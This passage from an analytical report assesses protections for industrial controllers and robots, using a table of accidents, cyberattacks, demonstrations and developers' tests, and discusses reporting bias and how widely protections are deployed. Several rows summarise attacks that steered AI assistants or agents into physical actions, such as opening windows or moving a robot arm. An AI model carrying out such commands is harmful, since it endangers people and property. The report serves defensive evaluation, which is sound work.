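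At 95 percent confidence, the filter needs about 300 trials without a miss to support its figure of 1 in 100. The float switch needs 3,000, which would take 58 years at one a week, so the owner has to rely on records of similar switches elsewhere. But Bridges and colleagues warn that local conditions often affect reliability more than the type of component does.

To find a weakness that the layers share, the owner can give a tester control of the workstation and see which layers the tester manages to change. Testing each layer separately doesn't reveal this kind of weakness.

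### How the protections fared in practice

The table compares cases from every kind of protection described above. "Bypassed" means that the protection was active but someone got around it. In a demonstration, researchers tried to gain control of a system, while in a developers' test, the developers examined their own protection.

| Case | Setting | Protection and its state | Highest authority gained | Physical result |
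|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Accident | Independent interlocks: absent | None (software faults) | Six overdoses, at least three deaths |
| Therac-20 | Accident | Independent interlocks: held | None (software fault) | No injuries |
| Stuxnet | Attack | Signed control logic: absent | Reprogramming | Sabotaged centrifuges |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Attack | Network boundary: bypassed | Reprogramming | Power cut to about 225,000 customers |
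| Triton, 2017 | Attack | Key switch: left open. Internal fault checks: held | Reprogramming | Two safe shutdowns |
| Lviv heating, 2024 | Attack | Segregation: inadequate | Reprogramming | Loss of heating, extent disputed |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Attack | Firmware signing: absent or switched off | Reprogramming | Remote control lost, generation continued |
| American water utilities, 2026 | Attack | Segregation: absent | Reprogramming | Unsafe conditions without alarms |
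| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Demonstration | Firmware signing: absent | Reprogramming | Steering and brakes affected |
| Tesla Model S, 2016 | Demonstration | Firmware signing: absent | Reprogramming | Remote control of a moving car |
| Tesla, 2017 | Demonstration | Firmware signing: bypassed | Reprogramming | Remote control of several units |
| Nissan Leaf, 2025 | Demonstration | Gateway filtering: bypassed | Command | Steering wheel turned in a moving car |
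| Gemini assistants, 2025 | Demonstration | Authorisation: absent | Command | Windows opened, boiler switched on |
| PLCBench, 2026 | Demonstration | Segregation: absent by design | Command | 75 of 240 attempts succeeded on simulated processes |
| Booz Allen laboratory, 2026 | Demonstration | Segregation: bypassed | Command, with administrator rights on a robot arm | Robot arm moved |
| RoboGuard, 2025 | Developers' test | Plan filter: held on the real robot | None | No harmful request carried out |
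| APEXA, 2026 | Developers' test | Limits in code: held | None | None (simulated motors) |
| Trapped-ion filter, 2026 | Developers' test | Script check: held, except against some disguised scripts | Command beyond the limits | None (empty trap) |
| AuthGuard-R, 2026 | Developers' test | Signed missions: held | None | None (no robot) |

In all six attacks the intruders gained reprogramming authority, but the damage ranged from sabotaged centrifuges to wind and solar farms that kept generating electricity. An intruder's authority therefore predicts the harm poorly unless one also knows what the machine does and which protections remain.

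The attackers found the protection missing, inadequate or switched off, or got in with stolen credentials. None is known to have broken a correctly configured check on a controller. This gives owners some reason to switch on the protections they already have before buying new ones.

The protections held in nearly all the developers' tests and in none of the attack demonstrations. This may be because the systems differed, but also because of which results each group publishes. A researcher who fails to take over a car has little to present at a conference, and a developer whose filter fails will usually repair it before writing the paper.

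### Blocked attempts and hidden failures

The record of real attacks is similarly selective, because an attack that cuts off a city's heating makes the news, while a firewall that drops a message from an unknown sender leaves at most a log entry.

Suppose attackers try 1,000 plants that check signatures and 1,000 that don't, and succeed at 10 of the first group and 100 of the second. Signature checks have then cut the success rate from 10 percent to 1 percent. If every success becomes public but only 1 in 100 blocked attempts does, the public record will contain 10 successes and about 10 blocked attempts at plants with the checks, and 100 successes and 9 blocked attempts at plants without them. A reader would conclude that the checks cut the success rate from 92 percent to 50 percent, which is less than a twofold reduction when the real one is tenfold.

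In process safety, Bridges and colleagues count a near miss when staff find a protective layer out of action or when an incident reaches the last one or two layers. They think plants should report 20 to 100 near misses for each accident that causes a loss, but plants actually report about 2. This implies that 90 to 98 percent of near misses go unreported. The estimate covers accidents, and owners have additional reasons to keep attacks confidential.

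Some successful attacks stay hidden, which makes protections look better than they are. Triton went unnoticed after the refinery's first shutdown, and the attack on the Polish heat and power plant became public only after about eight months.

TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites Waterfall Security's count of 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025. Waterfall sells one-way gateways, so it gains if plants worry about such attacks. Even if the count is exact, it leaves out attacks that had no physical impact, so it can't be used to calculate how often a protection worked.

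### How common the protections are

To judge from the attacks whether signing works, we also need to know how many plants use it. If only 1 controller in 10 checks signatures, 9 out of 10 attacks on randomly chosen controllers will hit one that doesn't, even if the check is worthless. Signatures may have been missing at Natanz and at the Polish farms partly because signing was rare.

Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told TechTarget that many plants lack basic protection, with little beyond an inventory of their equipment and a supposed air gap, or complete separation from other networks. He thinks the vast majority no longer have such a gap. Both claims are his opinion and aren't based on a measurement.

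The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. This matters for segregation because an owner who can't run the plant by hand will hesitate to disconnect a misbehaving agent. The figure doesn't show how many plants divide their networks or check signatures. It comes through an industry coalition that campaigns for more spending on plant security, and The IT Nerd gives neither the number of respondents nor the survey's sponsor.

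The same post quotes John Strand, who owns a security company, on why deployment may remain low. He argues that some old systems can't be isolated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems, and that taking them offline could interrupt power or water supplies. Owners of such plants may already know what the guidance recommends.

A questionnaire can also overstate protection. The Polish farms with the newest installed firmware could truthfully have reported that their controllers were able to check signatures, although nobody had switched the check on. It would be more useful to send someone to each plant to try loading a harmless unsigned file onto a spare controller and record whether the controller rejected it.
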